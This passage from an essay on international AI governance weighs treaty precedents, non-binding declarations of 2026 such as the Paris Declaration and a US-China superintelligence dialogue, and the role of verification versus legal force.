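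Researchers who use precedents to design AI treaties make limited claims for those precedents. Scher and colleagues cite one for almost every article of their draft, but write that precedents show a plan can be carried out, "not that it will be effective". They point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. They think a single superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe, so by their standard a treaty with that record would have failed. Finke ranks precedent last of four criteria for deciding when to relax limits on AI, behind accuracy, national sovereignty and ease of verification.

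Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) examines the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after 1945. It concludes that radical proposals can win wide support when a technology seems to threaten human survival, but that the support may be fragile or cynical. The number of countries that sign an AI treaty may therefore be a poor measure of lasting support. The United States, for example, signed the AI Convention, and within five months a new administration was rejecting even non-binding declarations.

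Larger samples help answer narrow questions. Finke compared the proposed four-month notice period with those in 86 agreements and found it shorter than most. Statistical studies of whether treaties achieve their aims cover more cases, but they average results across treaties on very different subjects. None of these studies can show what the United States and China would do about superintelligence, which no earlier treaty has covered.

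### Agreements that bind nobody

Non-binding agreements start much faster than binding ones. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before companies release the most advanced models. It asks UN members only to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capabilities, though Garekar describes the document as a call for binding international oversight. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories.

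Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. Developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models and to build in ways to shut them down, including during training. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. Companies cannot join a treaty like the AI Convention, but the firms that build the models can make promises directly in a declaration, though the signatories can ignore this one without breaking any law.

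The United States and China have also begun with informal steps. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Scher and colleagues propose a joint declaration by the two leaders as the first stage towards the treaty they recommend, so these talks could be a beginning, but they include no limit on AI training and no way to check compliance.

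The history of data protection offers evidence for both binding and non-binding agreements. The Council of Europe's non-binding 1973 and 1974 resolutions shaped national laws and prepared the way for Convention 108. The OECD's 1980 guidelines needed no ratification and reached the United States and Japan, neither of which has joined the Convention. Japan later based a law on them, but the United States still has no general privacy law.

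Non-binding texts are also easier to update. The OECD can revise its definition of AI whenever its members agree, but once the AI Convention is in force, changing the same definition there will require every party's acceptance.

For a treaty that limits AI, verification may matter more than legal force. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, yet international inspectors checked Iran's compliance. Convention 108 has been legally binding since 1985, but nobody inspects its members. The Iran deal took effect within six months, but the United States withdrew in May 2018 without having to give notice. Scher and colleagues' draft would require a year's notice.
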